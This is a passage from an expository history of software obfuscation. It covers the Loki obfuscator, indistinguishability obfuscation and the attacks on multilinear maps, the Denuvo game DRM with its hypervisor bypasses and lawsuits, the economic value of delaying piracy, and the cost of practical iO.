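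Most of these defences target a single attack, so an attacker can switch to another. Schloegel, Blazytko and colleagues (2022), several of whom had written Syntia, designed *Loki* to resist all the known automatic attacks at once. They assumed an attacker who knows Loki's design and adapts the attack tools to it.

They first found that deleting instructions whose results are never used, a routine compiler step, removed more than half of the code in the handlers of the commercial products VMProtect and Themida, but only about 1% in Loki's. Tigress used only 16 different mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions across 7,000 handlers, so an attacker could learn to recognise them. Loki generates its own expressions and checks them formally. It used about 5,500, and MBA-Blast could simplify 0.5% of them.

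Making an expression longer does not protect it against synthesis, so a handler has to compute a function that has no simple form. Tigress can merge several operations into one handler, but each operation has its own output, which an attacker can sample separately. Synthesis succeeded on 67% of Tigress's handlers. Loki builds deeper formulas into its handlers, which reduced the success rate to 19%.

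Loki's runtime overhead was up to 40 times lower than that of the commercial products. On five cryptographic algorithms, its programs executed about 4,100 handlers on average, compared with 47,000 to 291,000 for VMProtect and Themida. So the commercial products were slower without being harder to analyse automatically. Loki's own results were measured against the attack tools of 2022, and no hardness assumption prevents a better synthesiser from raising the 19%.

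### How strong the evidence is

Success rates like these depend on what the attacker wants. In their 2016 survey, Schrittwieser and colleagues distinguished four goals: finding data, finding a piece of code, extracting that code, and understanding it. They rated each type of obfuscation against pattern matching, automatic static analysis, automatic dynamic analysis, and a human analyst using any of these tools. Language models have since begun to share the human analyst's role.

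They judged that virtualisation defeats pattern matching, the fast method that virus scanners rely on, but does little to stop dynamic analysis from finding data and only adds work for a human who wants to understand the code. Like De Sutter, they expected a patient analyst to succeed eventually, and cited the reverse engineering of Skype and Dropbox, both heavily obfuscated.

Ratings of this kind become outdated quickly. The survey concluded that virtualisation fundamentally prevented automatic dynamic tools from extracting code, because the best tool then available could find the code but not produce a working program. Two years later, Salwan and colleagues extracted the code from all 920 of their samples. Their result covers only small functions with few paths, and the survey had likewise found that most of the powerful methods were proven only on small examples.

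In their review of evaluation methods, Schrittwieser and Kochberger also found that only five of the 572 papers both proposed a new technique and measured what happens when the other side adapts to it. They argue that this test often takes little extra work and matters because attackers look for the easiest route. A defence that blocks one route may leave a nearly identical one open. They also identify nine challenges for the field, which threaten the validity, reproducibility and interpretation of results.

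Only 20 of the 572 papers included experiments with people. Basile and Ceccato's *Towards a Unified Software Attack Model to Assess Software Protections* (2013) describes such experiments as more reliable than code metrics but very expensive.

Ceccato and other colleagues ran five controlled experiments in which students had to explain or attack decompiled Java programs. Replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones hindered the attacks more than opaque predicates did. Names make no difference to a solver, so a defence that slows people may do nothing against tools, and vice versa. The subjects were students, and the programs used neither virtual machines nor disguised arithmetic, so the results can't be used to estimate how long the strongest commercial protections delay a professional.

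## 2013 to 2021: obfuscation with a security proof

For twelve years after cryptographers defined iO, nobody had an efficient obfuscator that might achieve it for general programs. Garg, Gentry and colleagues proposed the first one in *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (2013). They called it a candidate because its security depended on a new assumption, which they could support only with a proof in an idealised model. Over the next few years attackers broke this candidate and many of its successors. In 2020 three cryptographers found a construction based on assumptions that others had already studied for different purposes.

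### A program as a product of matrices

The 2013 candidate first turns the program into a branching program, a flowchart that reads one input bit at each step. It then writes each step as two matrices (square grids of numbers), one for each value of the bit. To run the program, the user picks the matrix that matches the input bit at each step and multiplies the chosen matrices in order.

Apon, Huang and colleagues, in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, work through a program with a single AND gate, which outputs 1 only if its input bits *a* and *b* are both 1. The flowchart has four positions: start, middle, reject and accept. If *a* is 1 the user moves from start to middle, and if *b* is then 1, from middle to accept. A 0 at either step leads to reject. The matrices are:

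```
a = 0:        a = 1:        b = 0:        b = 1:
1 0 1 0       1 1 0 0       1 0 0 0       1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0       0 1 0 0       0 1 1 0       0 1 0 1
0 0 1 0       0 0 1 0       0 0 1 0       0 0 1 0
0 0 0 1       0 0 0 1       0 0 0 1       0 0 0 1
```

A 1 in row 1, column 2 means that the step can lead from the first position to the second. The 1s on the diagonal mean that the step can also leave the position unchanged. The user starts with the row (1, 0, 0, 0), which marks the start position. To multiply a row of 0s and 1s by a matrix, the user adds the matrix rows whose numbers match the positions of the 1s. For *a* = 1 this gives (1, 1, 0, 0). For *b* = 1 the user then adds the first two rows of the last matrix and gets (1, 1, 0, 1). The 1 in the last position means that a path leads to accept, so the output is 1. With *b* = 0 the result is (1, 1, 1, 0), and the output is 0.

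Garg and colleagues used a different conversion, based on a 1986 theorem by David Barrington. It needs only 5 × 5 matrices, but a circuit *d* gates deep can require 4^*d* steps. At a depth of ten, that is about a million steps, so the method suits only shallow circuits.

### Random factors that cancel

Anyone can read the flowchart from these matrices, so the obfuscator disguises them with a technique that Joe Kilian published in 1988. It picks random invertible matrices *R*₀, *R*₁ and *R*₂ and inserts each one next to its inverse. If *s* is the starting row, *A* and *B* are the chosen matrices, and *t* is a column that picks out the last entry, the user computes:

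```
(s R0⁻¹) × (R0 A R1⁻¹) × (R1 B R2⁻¹) × (R2 t)  =  s A B t
```

The program contains only the four products in brackets. Someone who has the matrices for a single input learns only the result from them. But a program that works on every input must include both matrices for each step, so an attacker has more matrices to analyze.

When a program reads the same input bit at several steps, an attacker can treat it as 0 at one step and 1 at another, and so compute something the original program never would. Garg and colleagues prevent this by multiplying each matrix by a random number. These numbers cancel at the end only if the user gives each bit the same value at every step. An attacker can also stop early and compare the partial products for two inputs to learn whether both have reached the same position. To prevent this, the obfuscator enlarges the matrices with random entries that disappear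 only when the user multiplies by special vectors at both ends.

An attacker can still do any other arithmetic with the matrices, such as inverting them, so Garg and colleagues encoded every number in them.

### Encodings with a test for zero

The encodings come from a multilinear map, a scheme that lets anyone add and multiply hidden numbers up to a fixed limit. The user can test whether the result is zero, but only at the end. This is enough to run a matrix program whose output is 0 or 1. Two such maps appeared in 2013. Garg, Gentry and Shai Halevi based theirs on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while Jean-Sébastien Coron, Tancrède Lepoint and Mehdi Tibouchi used whole numbers.

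In a simplified version of the lattice map, all arithmetic is modulo a large public number *q*. After *k* multiplications, an encoding of *m* and the public value for testing it are:

```
encoding of m:   (m + g r) / z^k
test value:      h z^k / g
```

The numbers *g*, *h* and *z* are secret, *r* is random noise, and all but *z* are small compared with *q*. Multiplying the encoding by the test value cancels *z* and leaves *hr* + *hm*/*g*. If *m* is 0, the result is *hr*, which is small. Otherwise, dividing by *g* modulo *q* almost always gives a large number.

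For example, let *q* = 10,007, *g* = 7, *h* = 2 and *r* = 3. If *m* = 0, the test gives 6. If *m* = 1, it gives 6 + 4289 = 4295, because 2 divided by 7 is 4289 modulo 10,007. Testing a partial product gives a meaningless result because the power of *z* is wrong.

### From shallow circuits to all programs

To cover deeper programs, Garg and colleagues used fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The vendor encrypts the program under two keys and publishes both versions. The user runs both on the same input and gets two encryptions of the answer. A small obfuscated program then checks that the user did this correctly and, if so, decrypts one of the two encryptions. Only this small program has to go through the matrix method, and its circuit is shallow.

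The small program contains the first key and decrypts the first answer, but it could instead contain the second key and decrypt the second answer. The check ensures that the answers agree, so the two versions behave identically and iO hides which one the vendor used. While the small program holds only the first key, ordinary encryption protects everything under the second key. The security proof can therefore replace the second encrypted program with an equivalent one, switch the small program to the second key, and then replace the first encrypted program.

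This answers the objection that a vendor who had an equivalent program without the secret could ship that instead. Both versions of the small program contain a secret key, and the proof switches between them.

Garg and colleagues also described how a software vendor could use obfuscation to release a restricted demo. The vendor could switch off features in the user interface and obfuscate the result. Nobody could distinguish the obfuscated demo from an obfuscated program of the same size and behaviour from which developers had carefully removed the code for those features.

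### The first implementation

In 2014 Apon and colleagues built the first working obfuscator of this type, using the whole-number map. The largest program they obfuscated was a point function that checks a 16-bit password. This check needs only 15 AND gates. They chose parameters meant to make known attacks on the encodings take about 2⁵² steps. They ran the obfuscator on 32 processor cores.

| Password length | Time to obfuscate | Size of the program | Time to check one password |
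|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17 minutes | 1.8 GB | 58 seconds |
| 12 bits | 81 minutes | 9.1 GB | 3.6 minutes |
| 16 bits | 6.5 hours | 31 GB | 11 minutes |

They also published a challenge, a 25 GB program that accepts a single 14-bit password. The four-digit licence code from the first section would fit in 14 bits, so the program does about as much as the comparison "*x* = 4821". Checking one password took 245 minutes on a PC, so trying all 16,384 would have taken 7.6 years.

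Bernstein, Hülsing and colleagues (2015), in *Bad directions in cryptographic hash functions*, sped up the search for the password instead of attacking the encodings. The original program multiplied whole matrices together and let the numbers grow very large. They cut the time to test each password to under five minutes by multiplying a single row through the matrices and reducing the numbers modulo *q* as they went. Twenty PCs then found the password in 23 hours.

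Bernstein and colleagues then reused work between passwords. An attacker can compute the product for each of the 128 possible first halves of the password and each of the 128 second halves, and combine these products in pairs, so each full password needs only one short calculation. With these improvements, they found the password again in 19 minutes on 21 PCs.

The search shows how far the method was from being useful, but not whether the encodings were secure, since no obfuscator can protect a secret that short. Apon and colleagues adopted the faster way of running the program, which is why the 16-bit check in the table takes 11 minutes instead of three hours or more. They pointed out that a vendor could protect a password far more efficiently by publishing a hash of it. They had chosen point functions because no more interesting function was small enough.

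### How the zero test leaked

The encodings themselves failed because a successful zero test reveals more than whether the hidden value is zero. In the example above, the test returned 6, which is exactly *h* × *r*. An attacker who gets 6, 10 and 14 from three successful tests can compute their greatest common divisor, 2, which is probably the secret *h*. The hidden values in the real maps are polynomials or bundles of many numbers, so the attacker needs more algebra. But each successful test still gives an exact equation between secrets, because the result is too small for the reduction modulo *q* to change it.

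The whole-number map was the first to be broken, in 2015. Its secrets include many large prime numbers, and only their product is public. *Cryptanalysis of the CLT13 Multilinear Map* (Cheon, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives the full version of the attack. The attack arranges many zero-test results in matrices and uses standard linear algebra to separate the contributions of the individual primes, which reveals all of the map's secrets. Later in 2015, *Cryptanalysis of GGH15 Multilinear Maps* (Coron, Lee and colleagues, 2015) broke a key-agreement protocol based on a third map, first in a simple version and then with its extra safeguards.

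These attacks worked best against applications that publish encodings of zero, as key agreement between several parties does. Obfuscated programs publish none, so most obfuscators survived at first. *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13* describes attacks that do break the 2013 candidate when the obfuscated program reads one group of input bits only at the beginning, another only in the middle and a third only at the end. The paper also breaks simple versions of two later designs that obfuscate circuits directly, even when the circuit computes a point function.

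### Annihilation attacks

In 2016 Miles, Sahai and Zhandry showed how to attack obfuscators that publish no encodings of zero. Running an obfuscated program often produces an encoding of zero at the end, and the attacker can use the numbers that result from testing it for zero.

Their attack distinguishes two programs that always output 0. In one, every matrix is the identity matrix, which leaves any row unchanged. In the other, two of the matrices for the same input bit swap the two entries of a row. Swapping twice restores the original order, so the two programs are equivalent. iO therefore requires that nobody can tell their obfuscations apart.

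The attacker runs the program on several inputs and looks for a polynomial that gives zero on the test results from one program but not on those from the other. Suppose three tests on the first program return *xr*, *xr*² and *x*, where *x* and *r* are secret. The square of the first result minus the product of the other two is always zero, so the attacker can use this polynomial without learning *x* or *r*. If *x* = 2 and *r* = 3, for instance, the results are 6, 18 and 2, and 6² − 18 × 2 = 0. If the second program returns *x*³*r*, *xr* and *x*, the same secrets give 24, 6 and 2, and 24² − 6 × 2 = 564.

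In the real lattice map, the polynomial gives a multiple of a secret value instead of zero. The attacker can collect many such multiples and use them to recognise others, although the argument that this works is partly heuristic. Finding a suitable polynomial can be very hard in general. Miles and colleagues found one by choosing simple programs and grouping the unknowns until only a few remained.

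This attack broke five successors of the 2013 candidate when they used the lattice map. The 2013 candidate's extra random entries blocked it, but Chen, Gentry and Halevi soon adapted the idea to attack that candidate too. *Zeroizing Attacks on Indistinguishability Obfuscation over CLT13* covers the same six obfuscators built on the whole-number map, in versions that read one input bit per step. For each, there is a program whose obfuscation lets an attacker recover the map's secrets.

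Several of these obfuscators had correct security proofs, but the proofs assumed an idealised map whose zero test reveals only whether a value is zero. Miles and colleagues defined a more realistic model in which a successful test also returns a number, and researchers soon designed obfuscators that they could prove secure in a model of that kind. That model still left out some attacks. In *Cryptanalyses of branching program obfuscations over GGH13 multilinear map*, Cheon, Hhan and colleagues used algorithms for the lattice problem NTRU to attack all the existing branching-program obfuscators based on the lattice map, at every recommended parameter setting.

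### Reducing the multiplications to two

A matrix program needs a map that can multiply together one hidden number for each step of the program. After the attacks, researchers looked for constructions that need fewer multiplications (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022, *Indistinguishability obfuscation*). They reduced the requirement to products of three hidden numbers, but the only known maps that could compute these products were the ones that attackers had been breaking.

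Cryptographers could already multiply two hidden numbers using pairings, which are maps on elliptic curves that they had used in other schemes for years. A pairing takes two numbers hidden in exponents and gives their product, hidden in a different group where no further pairing is possible. The first obfuscators based on pairings also needed new kinds of pseudorandom generator, and attackers broke some of those.

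Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, removed the need for an untested ingredient. They proved that iO exists for all programs if four assumptions hold:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Given many linear equations in secret numbers, modulo a large number and each slightly wrong, nobody can efficiently find the secrets. Cryptographers have used this assumption since 2005, including for fully homomorphic encryption.
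- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** The equations are similar, but most are exactly right and a few are completely wrong. The problem comes from the study of error-correcting codes in the 1950s.
- **A local pseudorandom generator.** Some function stretches a random seed into a noticeably longer string that looks random, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits. Oded Goldreich proposed such functions for cryptography in 2000.
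- **A pairing assumption.** The preprint uses one called SXDH, from 2005, while the published version, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021), uses the Decision Linear assumption (DLIN), from 2004. DLIN says that someone who sees *g*^*x*, *g*^*y*, *g*^(*xr*) and *g*^(*ys*) cannot distinguish *g*^(*r*+*s*) from a random element.

The proof needs strong versions of these assumptions, in which an attacker's advantage shrinks almost exponentially as the numbers get longer.

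Earlier work had reduced the problem to building one kind of pseudorandom generator. Its user must be able to compute the output without multiplying more than two secret values together, because a pairing allows no more than that. In an ordinary local generator, an output bit might depend on the product of five secret seed bits.

Jain and colleagues solved this by publishing the seed in disguised form. For each seed bit σ, they publish coefficients *a* and the number

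```
b = a·s + e + σ
```

where *s* is a short list of secret numbers, *a*·*s* is their sum weighted by *a*, and the error *e* is nearly always 0. Where it is 0, *b* − *a*·*s* equals σ, so the user can compute the generator from *b* − *a*·*s* instead. Multiplying several of these expressions together produces terms such as *s*₁*s*₂*s*₃, but whoever prepares the seed can calculate those products in advance and supply each as a single secret number. Because *s* is much shorter than the seed, this does not take up too much space.

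The errors make some outputs wrong. If one seed position in 1,000 has an error and each output depends on five positions, about one output in 200 is affected. Because wrong outputs are rare, Jain and colleagues could compress the list of corrections into two small tables of secret numbers. Recovering a correction requires multiplying only pairs of those numbers, which a pairing can do.

### The route through functional encryption

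Jain and colleagues used the special generator to build iO indirectly, through functional encryption. In functional encryption, the holder of a key for a function *F* can decrypt a ciphertext of *x* to get *F*(*x*), but learns nothing else about *x*. Two groups found a way to turn functional encryption into iO in 2015, as Vitalik (2026) recounts in *Obfuscation*.

The user runs the obfuscated program one input bit at a time. It contains a key for each input bit and a ciphertext that hides the original program. The first key turns the ciphertext into two new ones, one for inputs that begin with 0 and one for inputs that begin with 1. The user keeps the one that matches the input and applies the next key, which splits it again. After the last bit, a final key reveals the original program's output on that input. For the licence check, a user who types 4821 would take 14 such steps, following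 the binary digits 01001011010101.

Each key has to carry out the encryption for the next step. If encrypting took as long as the computation that the key performs, the sizes would multiply at each step and the obfuscated program would become exponentially large. The encryption therefore has to be much faster than the computation, and ordinary functional encryption does not have this property. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0*, summarise the 2020 route as follows:

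1. Build functional encryption that has short ciphertexts but handles only very simple functions, with weak security.
2. Extend it to general circuits.
3. Strengthen the security.
4. Convert it from secret-key to public-key encryption.
5. Make encryption fast as well as the ciphertexts short.
6. Convert the result into iO.

Their follow-up paper, first released in 2021, removed LWE from the assumptions and eliminated most of these conversions. The 2020 construction had needed LWE partly because working out the corrections for an input took as long as the whole computation. The new version prepares many inputs together, which reduces the computation per input enough to skip the fifth step. It also gave the first fully homomorphic encryption that does not depend on a lattice problem. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024)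 replaced the local generator with a second form of LPN.

All these versions still depend on pairings. A large quantum computer could recover the numbers that a pairing scheme hides in exponents, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such a computer would break their construction in polynomial time.

### Candidates based only on lattices

No efficient quantum attack on LWE is known, so several groups tried to build iO from lattices alone. Zvika Brakerski, Nico Döttling, Sanjam Garg and Giulio Malavolta proposed such a design in 2020. Two more designs followed, one by Romain Gay and Rafael Pass and the other by Hoeteck Wee and Daniel Wichs.

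These designs aim for a modest form of obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program is only slightly shorter than a table of all its outputs. Earlier work had shown how to turn that into full iO using LWE. Roughly, the vendor encrypts the program homomorphically, so that the user can compute an encryption of the entire table, and adds a short hint for decrypting it. But the hint also reveals something about the random errors in the encryption, and LWE is secure only if those errors stay secret. Each design therefore needed a new assumption that this leak is harmless.

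In 2021 Sam Hopkins, Jain and Lin found counterexamples to the assumptions of Gay and Pass and of Wee and Wichs. Those assumptions did not specify how to write each computation as a circuit, so Hopkins and colleagues wrote circuits that computed the right function but made the leaked errors reveal too much. This refuted the assumptions as stated but did not break the obfuscators, because a designer could choose other circuits. Lalita Devadas and colleagues then proposed a design with a fully specified assumption, which Jain, Lin, Paul Lou and Sahai broke in 2023 by solving a system of linear equations.

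### What the breaks taught

To an outsider, iO research from 2013 to 2019 looks much like the history of white-box cryptography. Jain and colleagues write that the cycles of attacks and fixes reduced confidence in iO. Many of the assumptions existed only to support a single construction, so few people had tried to refute them before it appeared. A user has little more reason to trust such an assumption than to trust the assurances of an ad hoc obfuscator's vendor.

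But because designers had written their assumptions down, attackers could refute them, and each refutation applied to every scheme that used the same assumption. The annihilation attacks exposed a specific gap between the idealised zero test and the real one, and later designers had to account for it in their proofs. After attackers broke some of the generators proposed for use with pairings, Jain and colleagues chose their next assumptions by studying where those attacks stopped working. Someone who breaks a commercial obfuscator learns how that product works, but the product has no stated security assumption that the break could refute.

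The assumptions that remained after 2021 were also used outside obfuscation. An efficient attack on DLIN would break many pairing-based encryption schemes, so cryptographers had reasons to look for one long before anyone used the assumption for iO. But if any of the three assumptions is false, the proof no longer guarantees that the obfuscator is secure, even if nobody knows how to attack it.

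## 2014 to 2026: Denuvo and the value of delay

While cryptographers searched for assumptions they could trust, companies kept buying ad hoc obfuscation for their products. The best-documented case is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which an Austrian company, now owned by Irdeto, sells to publishers of PC games. Maruccia, in *Denuvo may have reached the end as every protected PC game is now crackable*, traces it back to the football game FIFA 15 in 2014. Pirates announce when they crack a game, so anyone can see how many weeks its protection lasted, whereas most obfuscated software has no such record.

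### Tying a game to one machine

Games from online stores such as Steam usually come with digital rights management (DRM), code that checks whether the player has bought the game. VICE's *Despite Hacking Efforts, ‘Just Cause 3’ Remains Uncracked One Year Later* describes Denuvo as a lock around that DRM. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, the protected game takes a fingerprint of the computer's hardware, contacts Denuvo's servers from time to time, and keeps checking the hardware during play. Denuvo runs parts of the game's code on the kind of virtual machine described earlier, which makes the checks hard to find and remove.

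Developers can also choose where in the game they want checks. Someone called MTW told Waypoint, VICE's games site, that on the wrong machine the game then appears "insanely buggy" and may become unplayable. Collberg and Nagra recommended this kind of delayed failure. A cracker who gets the game to start can't be sure that it will keep working.

### How long games stayed uncracked

Most of this record comes from Tom's Hardware:

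| Period | Time from release to crack or bypass |
|---|---|
| 2014 | about a month |
| 2016 | more than a year for some games |
| 2017 | often none, with cracks on release day |
| 2018–2019 | weeks or months, until a full crack in 2019 |
| 2020–2025 | most games stayed uncracked |
| early 2026 | hours for several major releases |

At the start of 2016, the founder of the cracking forum 3DM said that its cracker had nearly given up on Just Cause 3, and predicted that within two years there would be no free games to download (Rock Paper Shotgun, *Frustrated Pirates Prophesise The Death Of Game Piracy*, 2016). Just Cause 3 went uncracked for a full year, but VICE noted that Doom and Rise of the Tomb Raider were cracked in the meantime. Tom's Hardware therefore exaggerates when it says that Denuvo's 2016 version was immune for a year and a half.

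Denuvo added VMProtect around 2018. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people, known as Empress and voices38, were working on cracking new versions. Doom: The Dark Ages was the first major Denuvo game of 2025 to be cracked. voices38, who cracked it, complained in the release notes that the work was getting harder and asked for donations to buy hardware (Maruccia, *Doom: The Dark Ages is the first Denuvo DRM game of 2025 to be cracked*).

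Few people were attacking Denuvo, so the record of cracks is poor evidence of how strong the protection was. If one person needs a month for each game, only twelve games are cracked in a year, and the others stay uncracked even if they are no harder to crack. Tom's Hardware attributes the shortage of attackers to the unusual mix of skill, stubbornness and free time that the work demands, usually without pay. Nobody published a test of how long a well-funded team would have taken.

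### Controlling what the program observes

In December 2025 a group called MKDev demonstrated a different approach on the game Persona 5 Royal. They used a hypervisor, which is software that runs beneath an operating system such as Windows and controls what information it gets about the hardware. When the protected game queries the processor about the machine, the hypervisor intercepts the query and returns the values that Denuvo's checks require, so the checks pass without being removed from the game.

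Suppose the licence check from the first section read *x* from the processor instead of the keyboard, and the buyer's machine reported 4821. On most other machines the check would fail. But a hypervisor could make any machine report 4821, and an attacker who owned one licensed machine could learn the number by observing that machine. The attacker would not have to invert the formula, find the comparison or change the code, so tamperproofing that looks for code changes would not detect the attack.

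Better obfuscation of the check would not have prevented this, because even a VBB-obfuscated program has to accept the right input wherever it comes from. Here, a licensed machine provides that input.

Crackers used to spend months on a single game, tracing the protection through the code and patching it. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reported in March 2026 that bypasses take far less work and that pirates were getting new games within hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Resident Evil Requiem was bypassed about an hour after release, and Crimson Desert on its release day.

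The method shifts some of the burden to the people who play the pirated games. They have to turn off major Windows security features and install a hypervisor from anonymous developers. An administrator of the piracy forum where these releases circulated warned that a flaw in the hypervisor could give an intruder undetectable access to the whole computer, even if its developers were honest. FitGirl, who repackages pirated games for easier download, at first refused to distribute the bypasses but relented when later versions needed fewer protections turned off.

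HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* reported that by April 2026 pirates had cracked or bypassed every known single-player Denuvo game except some virtual-reality titles. Most of these games had only been bypassed, not cracked.

### Countermeasures and full removal

Irdeto promised updated versions for the affected games. It ruled out moving Denuvo beneath Windows, where it could compete with a hypervisor on equal terms but would have far more control over paying customers' computers. TorrentFreak suggested that Denuvo could instead detect a hypervisor from its processor identifiers or the small delays it causes. One person who released bypasses argued that no ordinary program could ever detect them reliably.

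Another possible response is to make games check in with a server more often. Several games from the publisher 2K reportedly began to require online authorisation every 14 days. *Tom's Hardware* thought the bypass could not beat this, but *Denuvo, 2K Games Add 14-Day Online Check-Ins To Counter Piracy* reports that someone claiming to represent DenuvOwO, the group behind many of the bypasses, disagreed and said the group had already updated its releases of those games. A server that only grants permission leaves the whole game on the attacker's machine, unlike a server that runs a necessary part of the game.

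Other crackers kept removing the protection itself. The group RUNE released a version of Assassin's Creed Mirage without Denuvo or VMProtect. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* reports that RUNE removed 34 functions virtualised with VMProtect, 200 Denuvo virtual-machine cores, 261 other obfuscated functions and 25,000 relocated ones. The main program file shrank from 496 to 102 megabytes, so the protection made up about four fifths of the original file.

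The average frame rate rose by 15% and the minimum by 76%. Those figures come from one game on one fast PC, and Denuvo has long denied that its product slows games down. But if the figures are typical, paying customers had been getting a noticeably worse game than pirates would get.

### Suing the crackers

On September 14, 2026, Denuvo sued voices38 in a US federal court. Van der Sar, in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*, knew of no earlier case in which Denuvo had sued a cracker in a US federal court. Denuvo does not own the games, so it could not claim copyright infringement. It relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work and lets anyone harmed by this sue. Denuvo listed 26 games in its complaint and asked for damages and an order barring voices38 from cracking any more games, including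 future ones.

The court let Denuvo subpoena Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, to identify voices38. By late November none had supplied a usable name, as Van der Sar reported in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto*. Discord's record belonged to a deleted user, and Reddit objected to the request. Valve handed over data on seven accounts with different email addresses and conflicting billing names. Denuvo asked for another 90 days, and voices38 kept releasing cracks.

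The suit had more visible effects on people it did not name. DenuvOwO reportedly disbanded, probably because of the suit, and the forum that had carried its releases deleted the links and banned some members. Tom's Hardware expected others to reproduce the bypass fairly easily because DenuvOwO had built it from common open-source tools.

Legal action can add a risk for crackers that obfuscation does not. A crack affects sales only if it is published, and publishing it leaves accounts, links and payments to trace. Even a judgment against an unidentified defendant would make it easier for Denuvo to have those accounts and links removed. The law helps less against an attacker who wants a secret for private use and publishes nothing.

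### What a week is worth

A publisher can have good reason to pay for Denuvo even if it expects pirates to break every game eventually. Big games earn most of their money soon after release, so protection is useful if it lasts through those weeks. On this argument, obfuscation is valuable for the delay it causes rather than for secrecy. Collberg and colleagues had made a similar case in 1997.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam from September 2014 to the end of 2022 to estimate how much delaying a crack is worth. He inferred sales from user reviews and player counts, and found that a game earned about 19% less per week once a crack was available, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

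The total loss therefore depends on how much of a game's revenue is still to come when the crack appears. WN Hub's *Study* (2024) puts the loss at 20% for a crack in the release week, 5% after six weeks and almost nothing after twelve. If a crack costs 19% of later revenue and the total loss at six weeks is 5%, about a quarter of the revenue must come after week six.

A simple curve that halves the loss every three weeks fits these figures well. For a crack *n* weeks after release:

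```
loss(n)            = 20% × (1/2)^(n/3)
value of the delay = 20% − loss(n)
```

At twelve weeks the formula gives a loss of 1.25%, slightly more than Volckmann's estimate. For a game that would earn $50 million if nobody ever cracked it, the results are:

| Weeks until the crack | Loss to piracy | Value of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $0 |
| 1 | $7.9 million | $2.1 million |
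| 3 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 6 | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 12 | $0.6 million | $9.4 million |
| 52 | $0.0 million | $10.0 million |

The publisher would have to subtract Denuvo's fee and any sales lost to customers who dislike it. By this measure, Just Cause 3's full year without a crack was worth only about 6% more than its first twelve weeks. Volckmann therefore suggested removing Denuvo after three months. Some publishers do remove it, which also saves them money if reports of monthly fees are right.

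Comparing cracked and uncracked games would be misleading if crackers first targeted games that were selling unusually well or badly. Volckmann found no such pattern. According to heise online's *Games*, neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner. That makes the estimate more credible, although reviews and player counts are only rough guides to sales. Every game in the study had Denuvo, so it can't show how many people refuse to buy a game because of Denuvo. The data also end before the hypervisor bypasses. A bypass on release day may cost a publisher less than 20%, since some would-be pirates will not switch off their computer's defences to play.

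Full cracks still take time. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero’s Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reported that voices38 cracked the game in November 2026, less than a month after its release. On the curve above, three weeks of delay would be worth about 10% of revenue, provided nobody released a bypass sooner. The game had sold more than 4 million copies, but that figure covers all platforms and does not show how many sales Denuvo saved.

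### When delay is enough

The argument depends on how quickly the protected thing loses its value. If an algorithm gave its owner the same advantage every week for ten years, keeping it secret for the first six weeks would prevent only about 1% of the loss from an immediate leak. For a typical game in Volckmann's study, six weeks of protection prevents three quarters of the loss.

The number of products exposed by each break also matters. While crackers had to break each game separately, breaking one did little immediate harm to the next, and a publisher could treat the expected delay as specific to its own game. The bypass worked against the whole catalogue because every game depended on accurate information from the machine about itself. Most of the older games had little revenue left to lose, but publishers of new games were paying for the same protection and could no longer count on any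 delay.

A game publisher learns when its protection has failed, because pirates advertise the crack. Someone who extracts a trade secret has reason to keep quiet, so its owner may keep relying on protection that has already failed. Model weights can stay valuable for much longer than a game's launch season, and a thief can copy them just as quietly.

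## 2021 to 2026: making provable obfuscation fast enough to run

A secret that stays valuable for decades needs protection that does more than delay an attacker. The iO constructions of 2020 and 2021 are meant to provide it, but nobody can use them yet because the obfuscated program would take far too long to run.

### The cost of nested encryption

The usual route to iO runs one encrypted computation inside another. Vitalik Buterin describes the layers roughly like this:

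1. A scheme similar to fully homomorphic encryption evaluates the program.
2. A second scheme of the same kind carries out that evaluation.
3. Ordinary fully homomorphic encryption does the second scheme's work, once for each bit of an intermediate value several megabytes long.
4. Another scheme contains all of this, and the user repeats the whole process for each bit of the input.

The slowdowns from the four layers multiply, so if each made a computation a thousand times slower, together they would make it a trillion times slower. The repetitions slow it further. A two-megabyte value has 16 million bits, so the third step alone would repeat its work 16 million times.

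Buterin estimates that the total running time is above λ¹⁰, where λ is the security parameter. Breaking the scheme takes about 2^λ steps, and designers usually set λ to 100 or 120. With λ = 100, the user needs more than 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, operations. A processor that does a billion operations per second would take about 3,200 years to check one licence code.

Even that is only a lower limit. Buterin (2026) says in *Obfuscation (Part II)* that a realistic estimate would exceed the lifetime of the universe. The same processor could have done about 4 × 10²⁶ operations since the universe began.

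Buterin sees two ways forward. The first is that cryptographers could remove the bottlenecks one by one, as they did after 2010 with SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone has done a computation correctly. An obfuscated program that took a day to run on a powerful graphics processor would already be useful for some purposes. The second is that they could accept newer assumptions and get better at judging which are safe. Both designs below rely on newer assumptions.

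### Diamond iO: decrypting only the right answer

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replace the encryption that older designs repeat for each input bit with simple matrix multiplication.

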